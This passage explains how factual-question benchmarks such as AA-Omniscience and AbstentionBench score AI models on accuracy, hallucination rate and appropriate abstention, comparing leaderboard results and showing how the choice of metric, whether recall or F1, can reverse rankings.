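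The SimpleQA researchers also suggested a score with an explicit penalty for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted this approach with a penalty of 1. Their benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but doesn't state the size of the penalty. The net score is

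100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers both count as 0, so a model that never answers scores 0. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested when the benchmark came out in November 2025. The leading models have since improved so much that a score of 0 is no longer competitive.

The company also reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and a hallucination rate:

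wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It can mislead as a measure of how often users will see an error. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 6% wrong has a hallucination rate of 60%, while one that gets 40% right and 20% wrong has a rate of 33%, even though it makes more than three times as many errors.

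A revised version in October 2026 dropped questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), this lowered net scores by 2 points on average. At the start of November, the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader for each measure:

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
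| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones, so it is better only if an error does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. This comparison applies only to this prompt, because Fable might have abstained more if the prompt had stated a high penalty.

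These results also don't show which of the two models knows more. Accuracy counts every abstention as a failure, so it is only a lower bound on the counterfactual score. Gemini gave no fully right or wrong answer to about 37% of the questions. If it had been forced to answer these and had got a quarter right, it would have matched Fable's 68%. Fable's score could also have risen by up to 10 points.

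Newer models can also be accurate without being cautious. As of 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But its hallucination rate was 59%, so when it didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Instead of the net score, the company's overall index for ranking models gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model that abstained on every question would get the full 5%, as much as a model that always answered and was right half the time. The index also includes HLE-Diamond, a revised form of Humanity's Last Exam that still gives no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues had listed the original exam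 among the benchmarks that reward guessing. In a separate index for models that make decisions, Artificial Analysis now uses the exam's multiple-choice questions with an added option to decline, which is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed.

### Questions that have no right answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether models abstain when they should. It combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions in total, and labels each question by whether a model should abstain. A model should abstain if, for example, nobody knows the answer, or if the question rests on a false premise or leaves out something essential, such as a dog's weight in a question about a drug dose.

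The benchmark reports recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, as its main measure, and accuracy on the answerable questions separately. Abstaining on a question with no right answer loses little feedback, because any definite answer would have been wrong. But the labels depend on the question, not on whether a particular model would answer it correctly. If a model abstains on an answerable question that it would have got wrong, the benchmark counts this as a mistake, whereas classification quality counts it as correct.

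Recall alone favours models that abstain too much, since a model that always abstains scores 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because the models they tested rarely abstained on answerable questions. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain, uses F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Choosing between recall and F1 can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions call for abstention. One model abstains on 360 of them and on 240 answerable questions, while another abstains on 300 of them and on 50 answerable questions. The first has the higher recall, 90% against 75%, but the second has the higher F1, 80% against 72%.

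The original tests covered models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. They did show that accuracy is a poor substitute for a measure of abstention. Extra training in reasoning made models more accurate but reduced their abstention recall by 24% on average. More accurate models tended to abstain better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

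Small differences on this benchmark should be treated with caution, because another language model judges whether each response is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, though *TIAR* gives the figure as 82.3%. Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) checked the labels with four models of different sizes and found that most of the models reached the same ceiling or floor on the same dataset. It concludes that faulty labels penalise every model and make the differences between training methods look smaller than they are.
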